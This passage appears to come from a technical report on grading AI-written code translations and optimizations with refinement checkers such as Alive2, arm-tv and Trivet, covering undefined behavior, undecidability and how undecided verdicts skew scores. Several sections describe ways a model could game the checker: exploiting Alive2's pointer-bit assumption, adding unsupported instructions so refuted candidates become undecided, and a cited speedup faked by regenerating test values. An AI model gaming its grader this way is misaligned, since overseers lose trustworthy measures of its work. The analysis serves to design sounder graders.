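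Sometimes the candidate will receive inputs outside the reference's defined range, and the grader needs a rule for them. Refinement allows a Rust translation to *panic*, meaning to stop with an error, wherever the C program is undefined, but it doesn't require this. A grader that wants a panic has to demand it separately. The choice of rule changes the verdict on `return 1`:

| Rule for x = 2,147,483,647 | Required result | Verdict on `return 1` |
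|---|---|---|
| Plain refinement of the C reference | None | Pass |
| Input excluded from the domain | None | Pass |
| Stop with an error | A panic | Fail |
| Wrap around | 0 | Fail |

Wrapping is the better rule when other software already depends on the compiled reference's behavior, as it might with a checksum. For most new code, stopping is safer. *C history question*, a mailing-list discussion, quotes a C++ committee paper on why a 2018 proposal to make signed integers wrap around failed to win agreement. One reason was data from Google suggesting that over 90% of overflows are bugs that wrapping would not have fixed. In those cases, a candidate that wraps returns a wrong number and keeps running, while one that panics shows where the error happened. However, panicking means that an overflow that used to be harmless can now stop the program.

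## Alive2 and the checking of compiler optimizations

Alive2 applies refinement to compiler optimizations. It takes a function in LLVM IR before and after optimization, treats the original as the reference and the optimized version as the candidate, and uses an SMT solver to check whether refinement can fail. It runs automatically and needs no changes to LLVM. LLVM's optimizers rely on undefined behavior so often that, according to Lopes and colleagues, a tool that ignored it would raise too many false alarms to be practical.

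### From two functions to a set of queries

Alive2 turns each function into formulas, much as the earlier examples did for Java, but it has more to track. Every variable gets a formula for its value and a flag that is true when the value is poison. Another flag records whether the run has triggered immediate undefined behavior. An argument could be an ordinary number, poison or undef, so it needs four solver variables: the number, a flag for poison, a flag for undef, and a stand-in for the value undef takes. Because undef can take a different value at each use, Alive2 creates a new stand-in every time the function reads the argument.

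Alive2 unrolls loops to a chosen bound and excludes any run that would need more iterations. The right bound depends on the optimization. Some optimizations combine 32 iterations of a loop into a single iteration that handles 32 elements at once, so the original loop must be unrolled 64 times to cover two iterations of the new one.

Alive2 then runs a series of small queries instead of one large one, which is easier for the solver and gives clearer error messages. After confirming that the preconditions can be true, it checks that:

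- the candidate triggers undefined behavior only where the reference does
- both functions return in the same cases
- the candidate returns poison only where the reference does, and undef only where the reference returns undef or poison
- ordinary return values are equal
- the candidate's final memory refines the reference's

Every check after the first ignores inputs on which the reference is undefined. If no query finds a failure, Alive2 prints "Transformation seems to be correct!"

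### Why the queries have nested quantifiers

The following pair, adapted from *Alive2 Part 3*, doubles a 32-bit number. The reference adds x to itself, and the candidate shifts its bits one place to the left:

```llvm
define i32 @src(i32 %x) {
  %r = add i32 %x, %x
  ret i32 %r
}

define i32 @tgt(i32 %x) {
  %r = shl i32 %x, 1
  ret i32 %r
}
```

Alive2 accepts this pair but rejects it with the roles reversed because, as with y + y and 2 × y earlier, an undef x can make the sum odd but never the shifted value.

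The simple query from the earlier examples, which asks whether the two outputs can differ, doesn't work here. It would reject even two identical copies of the addition, because the solver could choose 0 + 0 for one and 0 + 1 for the other. Refinement requires only that the reference *could* have produced the candidate's output. If n stands for the arbitrary choices that a program makes during a run, the condition is:

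for every input i and output o, if candidate(i, n) = o for some n, then reference(i, m) allows o for some m.

To find a counterexample, the solver looks for the opposite:

there is an input i, an output o and a choice n such that candidate(i, n) = o, and for every choice m, reference(i, m) does not allow o.

The second formula has alternating quantifiers, with a "for every" inside a "there is". When the shift is the reference and the addition is the candidate, the solver can pick undef for x and 1 for the output, which the addition produces as 0 + 1. The solver must then show that none of the 2^32 values of m gives 1 when shifted, which is true because every result is even. In the original direction, with the addition as the reference, any even number 2m that the shift produces is also a possible result of the addition, as m + m. The solver therefore finds no counterexample, and the pair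 passes.

If the reference makes no arbitrary choices, the query has no inner "for every" and is as simple as the ones for the Java functions. Nondeterminism in the candidate alone adds little difficulty, because the solver needs to find only one bad choice.

### Pointers and memory

Memory makes the formulas much larger, because a write through one pointer might change what another pointer reads. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*, explain their solution with a function much like this one in C:

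```c
int f(int *input) {
    int *own = malloc(sizeof(int));
    *own = 5;
    int *other = g(input);
    *other = 8;
    return *own;
}
```

LLVM can remove the allocation and return 5 directly, which is valid only if `other` can't point to the same place as `own`. Alive2 represents a pointer as a block number and an offset within that block, and stores each block's contents in a separate array. If it stored all memory in one array, the solver would have to consider whether the two pointers could point to the same place. The function creates the block for `own` and never reveals its address, so neither `g` nor `other` can reach it under LLVM's rules. The write through `other` therefore doesn't change that block's array, and the formula for the return value simplifies to 5.

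Alive2 can check a call to g without a definition of g. It lets g return any value and change any memory that g can reach, and it assumes that if the candidate calls g with arguments and memory that refine the reference's, the results refine the reference's too. Once the loops are unrolled, the number of memory blocks has a fixed limit, so the solver has only a few cases to consider. In tests on five real programs, half of the pointers could refer to only one block, and about 80% to at most three.

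### What "correct" means as a grade

Compiler developers stop reading a tool's reports if too many are false alarms, so Lopes and colleagues aimed for none and accepted that Alive2 would miss some bugs. When a function uses an instruction that Alive2 doesn't support, the tool treats it as a call to an unknown function. If the solver finds a counterexample that depends on that call, Alive2 lists the unsupported features that prevented a verdict instead of reporting an error.

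To see how many bugs this policy causes Alive2 to miss, Lopes and colleagues picked 36 reports of LLVM bugs that other people had found. Alive2 detected 29 of them. It missed one because the program had an infinite loop, one because the loop needed about 65,000 iterations, and five because its memory encoding assumed that function calls don't change certain local variables. After they edited the seven programs to avoid these limits, Alive2 found the bugs in six and had not finished checking the seventh after an hour.

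A verdict of "correct" therefore means that Alive2 found no failure within its bounds and assumptions. It doesn't show whether the loop bound was large enough, whereas Kani warns when its bound is too small. The verdict also depends on the solver, Z3. While building Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in Z3 that could cause wrong answers.

Some of the assumptions are reasonable for a compiler but risky for a grader. Lee and colleagues justify several shortcuts by noting that LLVM isn't malicious and has limited reasoning ability. For example, they assume that the highest bit of an address is 1 for memory allocated inside the function and 0 for all other memory. On ordinary 64-bit systems, that bit is 0 for all of a program's memory. A candidate could therefore inspect the address of one of its local variables and return a wrong answer whenever the highest bit is 0. It would pass the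 check but fail on every real run. No compiler is likely to do this by accident, but a language model trained to satisfy the checker might learn to. The detection rate of 29 out of 36 was measured on accidental bugs, so it doesn't show how well Alive2 would detect code that exploits its assumptions.

Another risk is that a check passes without showing that the optimization is right. *Please don't use undef in tests (part 2)*, a post on LLVM's forum, says that about a third of LLVM's tests trigger undefined behavior, so Alive2 can't determine whether the optimizations they test are right.

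Alive2 compares functions one at a time, so it can't check optimizations that work across functions, such as replacing a call with the body of the called function or deleting an unused global variable. The 2021 version also couldn't handle exceptions, function pointers or volatile variables, and it supported only 54 of LLVM's 258 general-purpose built-in operations. When Lopes and colleagues compiled the database engine SQLite, LLVM's optimizations made about 12,200 changes to functions. Alive2 proved 2,314 of the changes correct and found 38 violations. About 7,500 involved unsupported features, and the solver ran out of time on most of the rest.

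Alive2 handles only fixed integer sizes, according to *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, so a proof that an optimization is correct for 32-bit integers doesn't cover the same optimization on 64-bit integers.

### The bugs it found in LLVM

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own tests, about 36,000 functions written to exercise its optimizations. LLVM already passed these tests, but most of them check only whether the optimized code contains the expected text. A test for replacing a division with a shift, for example, may check only that the output contains a shift instruction. Alive2 instead checks whether the optimized code behaves correctly on every input.

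Alive2 reported 121 violations. In 61 of them, the optimization mishandled undef or introduced a branch on undef or poison. Another 17 involved memory, and 15 were either errors in Alive2 or tests designed to fail when an outside tool runs. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 new bugs to LLVM's developers, and the two groups had together fixed 28 of them by the time the paper appeared in 2021.

One of these bugs was in an optimization that adds four 8-bit numbers faster by changing the order of the additions. The reference calculates ((a + b) + c) + d, and the candidate calculates (a + c) + (b + d). Both versions mark their additions as non-wrapping, so an overflow gives poison. Suppose a and c are 100, and b and d are −100. The reference's running total goes from 100 to 0 to 100 to 0, so it never overflows. The candidate first adds 100 and 100, which exceeds the 8-bit maximum of 127, so it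 returns poison instead of 0. Developers fixed the bug by removing the non-wrapping mark from the new additions. An ordinary test would probably have missed it, since additions that wrap around give 0 in either order.

The memory encoding led to 21 bug reports about memory optimizations, and developers had fixed 10 of those bugs by publication. In one case, the original code copied 64 bits, but the optimized code copied only the first 32.

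### Deciding what the reference language means

Many of these disagreements arose because different parts of the compiler were based on different interpretations of LLVM's official description, which is written in English, and not because of simple coding errors. In *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, which predates Alive2, Lopes and Regehr used a tool called Alive to check LLVM's optimizations on 44.8 million tiny functions. They found six bugs that developers could fix, and others that developers couldn't fix because no useful and consistent set of rules would have made all of LLVM's existing optimizations valid.

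The instruction `select`, which chooses between two values, was a typical problem. LLVM used to replace `select x, y, false` with `and x, y`. Both return true only if x and y are true. But if x is false and y is poison, `select` ignores y and returns false, while `and` returns poison. Whether this is a bug depends on how `select` treats poison, which the documentation left unclear. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible rules and found several in use in different parts of LLVM, a conflict that had caused it to miscompile real programs. They presented the options to LLVM's developers, helped them agree on one, and helped correct the documentation and the code. In all, they wrote or contributed to eight changes to LLVM's language reference.

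Memory allocation was harder, because no single rule gave acceptable results. The C function `malloc` returns a null pointer if it can't provide the requested memory. Some programs check for this and others don't, and an optimizer should preserve both kinds. Lee and colleagues considered two simple rules:

| Rule for `malloc` | Bad optimization it would allow |
|---|---|
| It always succeeds | Deleting a program's check for a null pointer |
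| It may return null at any time | Replacing a program that has no such check with one that exits immediately |

The second rule fails when the reference program writes to the new memory without checking the pointer. One of its possible runs then writes to a null pointer, which is undefined behavior, so refinement allows the optimized program to do anything, including exit immediately. Alive2 therefore runs the check under both rules and accepts an optimization only if it passes both times.

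These cases show that a reference program can't serve as a specification until people have agreed on what its language means. A counterexample may reveal an error in the candidate or an unnoticed disagreement about the language, so a grader that counts every counterexample against the candidate will sometimes penalize correct code.

### Checking machine code with arm-tv

Alive2 compares LLVM IR with LLVM IR, so it doesn't check the final step, in which LLVM turns the IR into machine code. LLVM's developers had come to rely on Alive2, and more than 900 issues in their bug tracker link to its online version. Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025), in *Translation Validation for LLVM’s AArch64 Backend*, built on it to check code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that most phones use. Their tool, arm-tv, works in four steps:

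1. LLVM compiles a function from IR to AArch64 code.
2. arm-tv translates that code back into IR, with extra instructions that simulate the processor's registers and stack.
3. LLVM's optimizer shortens the result.
4. Alive2 checks whether it refines the original function.

The translation back to IR must preserve the exact meaning of each machine instruction. Shifting a 64-bit number by 100 places gives poison in LLVM, but an AArch64 processor reduces 100 modulo 64 and shifts by 36. If arm-tv translated this shift directly into LLVM's, the candidate would seem less defined than it is and could wrongly fail the check. Berger and colleagues tested several existing translators and found that none handled such cases correctly.

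One set of translation rules was written by hand for about 1,400 instructions, and another was generated from ARM's official machine-readable description. Testing found many bugs in the handwritten rules but very few in the generated ones. After some optimization, Alive2 ran at nearly the same speed with either set.

The tool also checks conventions that aren't part of the IR, such as which registers a function must restore before it returns. Registers that a function shouldn't rely on start with arbitrary values. If the function relies on one anyway, the solver can find a value that causes a failure, whereas a test that set those registers to zero might pass.

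Between April 2022 and July 2025, Berger and colleagues used arm-tv to find 45 cases in which LLVM generated wrong machine code, and developers have fixed 39 of them. Most were found by testing randomly generated or modified functions. The tool found no errors in the code LLVM generated for SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of benchmarks, though it couldn't check many of the larger functions.

One bug shows why the type of undefined behavior matters. The original function loaded 16 bytes from memory, replaced the byte at a given position and stored all 16 back. LLVM compiled this into a single instruction that wrote the new byte directly to that position. If the position was 16 or more, the instruction overwrote unrelated memory, which an attacker might be able to exploit. In the IR, an invalid position makes the 16 bytes poison, so the compiled code may store anything in them but must leave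 the rest of memory alone. If LLVM had defined an invalid position as immediate undefined behavior, the single instruction would have been a valid refinement. The corrected code reduces the position modulo 16, so an invalid position may change the wrong byte but cannot affect memory outside the 16.

In another case, arm-tv reported an error in code that turned out to be correct. LLVM's rules and ARM's conventions conflicted over how to pass a one-bit argument in a larger register, and LLVM's two methods of generating AArch64 code handled the conflict differently. arm-tv followed one interpretation and rejected code based on the other. After a discussion, LLVM's developers chose the interpretation arm-tv had rejected, and Berger and colleagues changed the tool to match.

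### Removing undef from the language

LLVM developers have long been working to remove undef from LLVM IR to make such errors less likely. An automatic check warns contributors that undef is deprecated when they add new uses of it (LLVM, 2025).

Making uninitialized memory poison, as Lobo and colleagues plan, would on its own worsen an existing problem with copying raw memory. LLVM often copies four bytes by loading them as one 32-bit integer and storing that integer elsewhere. If a single bit is poison, all 32 bits of the copy become poison. If the bytes are part of a pointer, the integer also loses the record of which block the pointer belongs to. Lobo and colleagues therefore add a *byte type* that holds raw memory, tracks poison bit by bit and preserves pointer information.

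With these changes, Alive2 no longer reported errors in 11 of LLVM's tests, and 330 error reports from compiling Draco, a graphics program, disappeared. Some new reports also appeared. Some of these were false alarms caused by Alive2's imprecise tracking of local variables, and the rest concerned an optimization that LLVM's developers have long known to be wrong but keep because it makes programs faster. The byte type slowed the 20 benchmark programs by 0.8% on average, and making uninitialized memory poison did not change their average speed.

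Removing undef should also make checking faster, since each undef in the reference adds choices that the solver must rule out in the inner "for every". Some nested quantifiers will remain, because a frozen value in the reference is still an arbitrary choice.

For now, tools still need a rule for handling values loaded from memory. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes ODeSSy, which removes run-time checks after proving that they can never fail. Suppose a function loads an array's length and uses it both to limit a loop and to check each access. If the length in memory could be poison or undef, the two uses might get different numbers, and ODeSSy couldn't prove the check unnecessary. By default, it therefore assumes that loaded memory holds ordinary values and makes the caller responsible for ensuring this. Julia, Swift and Rust guarantee it for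 array lengths in safe code. In C, it holds only if the program never reads uninitialized memory and has no data races. Users can turn the assumption off, and ODeSSy then treats every loaded value as possibly poison.

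## When the checker cannot decide

A check can end with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Some of these *inconclusive verdicts* are unavoidable, because no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Most have ordinary causes, such as a solver running out of time, and more work can resolve many of them. A grader still needs a rule for scoring the candidates that remain undecided.

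### Why no algorithm decides every case

Suppose someone had a checker that always gave the right answer about equivalence. They could use it to find out whether any program P ever finishes, by comparing these two functions:

```python
def reference(n): return 0
def candidate(n): return 1 if finishes_within(P, n) else 0
```

The candidate runs P for n steps and returns 1 if P has finished by then. Both functions always finish. If P runs forever, they agree on every n. If P finishes after 5,000 steps, they differ from n = 5,000 onward. A perfect checker would therefore determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the *halting problem*, so a perfect checker can't exist.

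Proving that these two functions differ is easier than proving that they agree. Trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a counterexample if there is one. If there isn't, the search never ends, because matching results for any number of values don't prove that the functions agree on the rest.

Even if the reference never changes, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program matches it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide a property of programs' behavior unless every program has it or none does. This result, known as Rice's theorem, applies here because some programs return the same lists as the slow sort and others don't. Checkers are still possible if they accept only programs written in a restricted form or programs that come with a proof.

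The theorem also does not imply that any particular pair of functions is impossible to check. For example, with integers of unlimited size, a function that tests whether aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, for positive a, b and c and n above 2, is equivalent to one that always returns false. Proving that equivalence means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

### What the decidable cases cost

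Restricting the programs can make equivalence decidable, but the restrictions have to be severe. *On the computational complexity of dynamic slicing problems for program schemas* (2017) reviews results for one such approach, which studies *program schemas*, outlines of programs in which the operations are symbols with no fixed meaning. Paterson proved that equivalence is undecidable for the class of all schemas with at least two variables. It is decidable for a narrow class called Ianov schemas, but the problem is still NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time.

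Limiting sizes is more useful for grading code. A loop-free function on fixed-width integers has finitely many inputs, so a solver can always decide the query in principle. Jonáš and Strejček (2016) show in *On the Complexity of the Quantified Bit-Vector Arithmetic with Binary Encoding* that the difficulty depends on what the formula contains. Each entry in the table is a class of problems, and the corresponding formulas are among the hardest in that class.

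| Formula contains | Size counts every bit of a number | Size counts only the digits of the width |
|---|---|---|
| No quantifiers | NP | NEXPTIME |
| Quantifiers | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |
| Quantifiers and unknown functions | NEXPTIME | 2-NEXPTIME |

In NP, a proposed counterexample is quick to check but may be slow to find. PSPACE limits only memory use, which can grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the formula. NEXPTIME allows exponential time for checking a proposed solution, and 2-NEXPTIME allows doubly exponential time. AEXP(poly) allows exponential time and a polynomial number of switches between "there is" and "for every".

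The last column matches solvers' input files, which write widths as numbers. The number "64" has only two digits but specifies a width of 64 bits, so a short formula can describe enormous numbers. Ordinary programs rarely use integers wider than 64 bits, so the middle column is the better guide for them. The query for the two Java functions belongs in the first row, and Alive2's queries with nested quantifiers belong in the second.

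A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so equivalence of real programs is also decidable in principle. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states, so the practical obstacle is the amount of computation required.

### Everyday causes of inconclusive verdicts

Alive2's 2021 evaluation shows how common these verdicts can be. The tool checked about 24,200 changes that LLVM made to functions while compiling five programs, including SQLite. Each solver query was limited to one minute and one gigabyte of memory.

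| Result | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 5,364 | 22% |
| Refuted | 84 | 0.3% |
| Out of time | 5,472 | 23% |
| Out of memory | 462 | 2% |
| Unsupported feature | 12,840 | 53% |

Alive2 unrolls loops before checking, so every resulting query is finite and undecidability explains none of these failures. The most common unsupported features were function pointers and library functions for handling text and input/output. Supporting them takes more programming rather than a better solver. Checkers for C-to-Rust translations and database queries have similar gaps. Raising the solver's time limit from one minute to five helped only a little, increasing proofs by less than 5% and refutations by less than 17%.

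Multiplication and division cause many of the timeouts. A solver usually turns arithmetic on w-bit numbers into a circuit of logic gates. Adding two numbers takes about w one-bit adders, but long multiplication computes w² one-bit products, or 4,096 for 64-bit numbers, and then adds them. The circuit also obscures algebraic relationships. For unsigned integers, (x / y) × y is never greater than x, because division rounds down, but *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* reports that Alive2 couldn't prove this for 32-bit numbers in two hours.

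Mixing kinds of numbers adds to the difficulty. *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (2026) explains that an SMT solver handles each kind with a separate component, so reasoning about conversions between kinds takes a lot of computation.

### What undecided candidates do to a score

Suppose a checker examines 100 candidates, proves 60 correct, refutes 10 and can't decide the other 30. The true share of correct candidates could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, and the reported score depends on the rule for the undecided ones:

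| Undecided candidates | Score | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 60 / 100 = 60% | None of them is correct |
| Count as passes | 90 / 100 = 90% | All of them are correct |
| Are left out | 60 / 70 ≈ 86% | They are correct as often as the decided ones |

All three rules are in use. In *RTLREX*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier tool for reconstructing circuit designs returned TRUE if it found no counterexample before its time limit. Their own tool can return "unknown", and they keep undecided designs in the total but record them separately. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) leaves inconclusive cases out of all its analyses.

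The checker more often fails to decide larger and more inventive candidates, so the choice matters more than it would if undecided candidates were a random sample. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, note that a fast, correct rewrite may be too hard to prove within the search budget, while an easily proved one may bring little improvement. For example, replacing a slow recursion with a table of stored results requires an invariant that connects every table entry to the original recursion, whereas moving a repeated calculation out of a loop requires only a proof that its value doesn't change.

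The rule can therefore determine which of two models seems better. Suppose a more ambitious model has 45 candidates proved, 5 refuted and 50 undecided. It loses to the first model by 45% to 60% if undecided candidates count as failures, but wins by 95% to 90% if they count as passes and by 90% to 86% if they are left out. The evidence doesn't establish which model is better, since the true share of correct candidates could be from 45% to 95% for the ambitious model and from 60% to 90% for the first. Readers can see this if the report gives all three counts.

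When the score is a training reward, the rule for counting undecided candidates also affects what the model learns to write. A model could make its 10 refuted candidates impossible to analyze, perhaps by adding one unsupported instruction to each. Its score would rise to 100% if undecided candidates count as passes. It would also rise to 100% if they are left out, because only the 60 proved candidates would remain. It would stay at 60% if they count as failures.

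Partial credit has the same weakness. If a proved candidate earns 1 point and an undecided one earns r, the model gains by making the checker undecided on any candidate whose chance of being proved is below r. Only r = 0 removes this incentive. Dropping undecided candidates from the training data leaves the incentive in place, because many training methods reward results that beat the model's average, and a dropped candidate has about the same effect as an average one.

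Counting undecided candidates as failures also teaches the model to stay close to the reference. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) reports that checking a model's optimizations with Alive2 encouraged conservative behavior, and that the model's code didn't outperform that of Wyvern, a conventional optimizer. This is weak evidence about incentives, because the model was built to approximate such an optimizer. A grader can reduce the problem by also rewarding the candidate for achieving its purpose, such as running faster. Ye and colleagues count a rewrite as a success only if it has a proof and runs faster than the reference, so an unchanged copy doesn't count. Their agents succeeded on 156 of 189 functions.

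### Getting more verdicts from the same tools

Differential testing is the simplest fallback. If a candidate passes n random tests without a failure, then with 95% confidence it fails on less than about 3/n of the inputs that the generator produces. After a million tests, that bound is three in a million. Suppose the checker proves 60 of 100 candidates correct, refutes 10 and cannot decide 30, and tests then expose 5 of those 30 as faulty. The grader can report 60 proved, 25 tested only and 15 refuted, and the true share of correct candidates lies between 60% and 85%. Adding the 25 to the 60 would hide which candidates were only tested.

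Letting a language model judge the undecided cases is riskier. Ye and colleagues cite a system that combines a bounded checker with a model judge and has a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

For programs with loops, the grader can raise the bound in steps, for example from 2 iterations to 4, 8 and 16, and record the largest bound that the checker completed. Starting with a high bound can leave the grader without a verdict. When Alive2 ran on LLVM's own tests, it proved fewer cases as the bound rose, because more checks ran out of time or memory. If the checker can show that no run exceeds the current bound, as Kani can, the grader can stop there with a full proof.

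Splitting the proof can help when the whole query is too large. Tang and colleagues had to compare the original and new versions of a circuit that has 830 input bits and adds up 13 products. They built a third circuit by rewriting the original's final sum and keeping most of its structure. One tool proved the original equivalent to the third circuit because their structures were so similar. A second tool used algebra to prove the third circuit equivalent to the new version, so the original and new versions are equivalent. The parts of such a proof must cover every output and every case, or a fault could go undetected.

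The standard procedure settled 18 of 30 circuits, and additional proofs with their own time and resource limits settled the other 12. A grader comparing models should apply the same extra effort to every candidate, since otherwise the additional proofs would favor whichever model received more of it.

However, a smaller claim isn't always easier to prove. In some of the timeouts that *Quokka* (2025) analyzes, a language model had proposed an intermediate claim that was correct and trivial, but the solver couldn't prove it in time. In others, the claim was almost identical to the original goal, so the split didn't help.

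### Proofs written by a model

A proof assistant such as Lean can express more than an SMT solver, but it finds less of the proof automatically. A language model can supply the missing steps, and Lean then checks the proof with its *kernel*, a small program that is the only part of Lean users have to trust for this check.

If the model finds no proof, the candidate may still be correct. Lin and Chen (2026), in *OEIS-Equiv*, tested this with 200 pairs of programs that they had already proved equivalent. Each pair had one program found by an automated search, in an unfamiliar style, and one written by a language model. Six models each had one attempt per pair, without seeing Lean's error messages, and none proved more than 3 pairs equivalent. A grader that used any one of these models and treated a missing proof as a sign of error would have rejected at least 197 correct candidates.

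The models weren't the strongest available, and Wang and colleagues found that feedback from a checker often helps a great deal. But one-line scripts of Lean's standard proof commands solved 21 of the pairs, including 13 that no model solved, so a grader should try such scripts before paying for a model.

*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* introduced Trivet in September 2026, a tool that gives the model much more help. The paper lists three kinds of cases where Alive2 falls short: formulas that are too hard for the solver, optimizations that should hold for every integer width, and loops that run past the unrolling bound. A Lean proof can cover all three because it can use algebra, treat the width as a variable, and handle loops by induction.

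Trivet first writes an outline of the proof without using a language model. It finds the operations that could cause undefined behavior, splits the proof into cases, and completes those in which the reference is undefined or returns poison. To fill the remaining gaps, GPT-5.5 must prove that the functions return the same value when the reference is defined and that the candidate adds no undefined behavior. It uses Lean's error messages to correct failed attempts. Trivet rejects any proof that contains placeholders, relies on extra axioms, or changes the theorem or either program.

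At the same time, the model gets five attempts to find a counterexample. It proposes specific widths and inputs, and Trivet calculates both results in Lean. If the results violate refinement, Trivet turns the calculation into a proof that the candidate is wrong.

For loops, the model also has to find an invariant. In one of the paper's examples, all numbers are unsigned 64-bit integers, and a × b is not zero and fits in 64 bits:

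```c
// reference                          // candidate
x = n / a; q = 0;                     return n / (a * b);
while (x >= b) { x -= b; q += 1; }
return q;
```

The reference counts how many times it can subtract b from n / a. The model's invariant, with division rounding down, is q + x / b = n / (a × b). It holds at the start, when q is 0 and x is n / a. Each iteration adds 1 to q and lowers x / b by 1, so the sum doesn't change. At the end x is less than b, so x / b is 0 and q equals the candidate's result.

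The test set contained 148 changes based on real LLVM code, half of them correct and half incorrect. Both tools had two hours per case.

| Cases | Number | Decided by Trivet | Decided by Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, one width, correct | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Loop-free, one width, incorrect | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Loop-free, any width | 60 | 60 | Not supported |
| With a loop | 28 | 27 | Not run |

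The comparison is biased toward Trivet, because half of the 60 loop-free cases with one width were chosen because Alive2 could not finish them in 10 seconds. Trivet proved the earlier claim about (x / y) × y in under six minutes. On the 15 easy correct cases, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet's median time was almost eight minutes. It makes sense to run Alive2 first and use Trivet only for the cases Alive2 cannot finish.

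The outline accounts for much of Trivet's success. Without it, the same model decided 121 of the 148 cases. For the loop-free proofs that the model completed both ways, the average cost was $1.47 with the outline and $13.23 without it.

The one case Trivet left undecided was an incorrect change. The reference adds x to a total n times, and the candidate returns x × n. The two agree for all ordinary numbers, but if n is 0 and x is poison, the reference never uses x and returns 0, while the candidate returns poison. The model didn't find this counterexample in its five attempts, so a grader that counted undecided candidates as passes would have accepted a faulty optimization.

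Trivet handles only simple loops that the candidate replaces with loop-free code. It supports only integer instructions, not memory operations or floating-point arithmetic, so it would still leave most functions in a program like SQLite undecided.

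## Grading AI-written optimizations and refactorings

When a language model rewrites code to make it faster or tidier, the original code is the obvious reference, since its behavior should stay the same. A grader can then work in a loop:

1. The model proposes a rewrite.
2. A checker compares the rewrite with the original. It either accepts the rewrite or returns an error, ideally with a counterexample that the model can use in its next attempt.
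3. A separate measure scores what the rewrite was meant to improve, such as speed or structure.

The separate measure is needed because an unchanged copy of the original always passes the checker. In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, no accepted rewrite changed a program's behavior, but only 9.8% of the benchmarks ran at least as fast as with the conventional optimizer. A speed score without a reliable checker is worse, because leaving out work is an easy way to make a program faster. Ye and colleagues cite a system whose apparent sixfold speedup came from regenerating the test values instead of storing them.

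If the checker rejects a rewrite or gives no verdict, the user can keep the original code. The model's mistakes then mean a missed speedup, not incorrect code. Much of the possible speedup can be lost this way, though. In an earlier project on speeding up loops, Alive2 verified only 38% of a model's attempts.

### Alive2 as a training reward

Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, used Alive2 to train a small model, Qwen-3B, to optimize functions in LLVM IR. The model learned from InstCombine, the part of LLVM that replaces short instruction sequences with cheaper ones. Such replacements are known as *peephole optimizations*. In the main correctness stage, the reward for a final answer was

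r = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b.

Here t is 1 if the answer has the required format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves the rewrite correct, and m is 1 if the rewrite is identical to InstCombine's. Each is 0 otherwise. The last term, b, measures the rewrite's textual similarity to InstCombine's version on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | b |
| Right format, not proved correct | 1 + b |
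| Proved correct, different from InstCombine's | 2 + b |
| Identical to InstCombine's and proved correct | 4 |

If Alive2 can't decide whether a rewrite is correct, the rewrite gets no more reward than a wrong one, so the model gains nothing by writing code that Alive2 can't check. But a copy of the input still gets a reward of 2 + b. A later training stage removed this reward for copying by rewarding only rewrites that Alive2 proved correct and that had a lower estimated running time. The reward grew with the speedup, up to a limit.

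The model also learned from Alive2's error messages. During the correctness stage, it wrote a draft, predicted Alive2's verdict and explanation, and then gave a final answer. Fang and colleagues dropped the written predictions in the speed stage, and accuracy didn't fall.

They tested the model on 4,386 functions from the LLVM and GCC test suites:

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
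| Proved correct and changed | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Copy of the input | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Wrong behavior | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Inconclusive | 1.5% | 1.5% |

InstCombine could improve every function in the test, but only 1.2% of the untrained model's answers were faster than the input. A grader that counted only correct answers would still have given that model 73.2%. After an early round of training, the model copied its input less often, so it produced faster code but only 50.1% of its answers were correct.

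The final model's code was 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for InstCombine. These speedups were estimated by adding up each instruction's expected delay, not by timing the code. The model beat InstCombine on 20.1% of the functions and lost on 22.6%. In one function that stores two zeros in memory and reads them back as a single number, InstCombine kept the stores and the load, while the model returned 0. In another, InstCombine computed the constant result, −159, but the model left seven arithmetic instructions. Fang and colleagues suspect that training had discouraged the model from doing arithmetic, because a mistake would lose it the reward.

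The share of inconclusive results is low partly because the test includes only functions for which Alive2 could prove InstCombine's own version correct. This selects for code that Alive2 handles well. In its 2021 evaluation on whole programs, which also covered many other optimizations, Alive2 left 78% of the changes undecided.

### Adding an optimization to the compiler

Xu and colleagues gave coding agents the broader task of adding a new optimization rule to InstCombine itself. Their benchmark, PeepholeBench, has 19 tasks based on changes that LLVM's developers merged after September 1, 2025. The agent gets the original issue report and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs the modified compiler on many functions, using each input function as the reference and the compiler's output as the candidate.

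In one task, the reported code shifts the number 4 right by x places and keeps only the last bit. In binary, 4 is 100, so the result is 1 only when x is 2, and the compiler can replace both operations with the test x == 2. The human developer extended this rule to every power of two and added another for numbers whose binary digits are all ones, such as 15, for which the test becomes x < 4. One agent's patch covered only powers of two and only one of the two types of right shift.

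LLVM's own tests for the 19 changes contain 270 functions. Xu and colleagues generated 18,673 variants of them, for example by swapping operators or replacing constants with extreme values. A compiler's output counts as *valid* if Alive2 proves that it refines the input and a second tool, llvm-mca, doesn't estimate it to be slower. A patch is valid only if all its outputs are. The agents used four models, all now old, and attempted each task three times. The table shows the share of attempts that met each standard.

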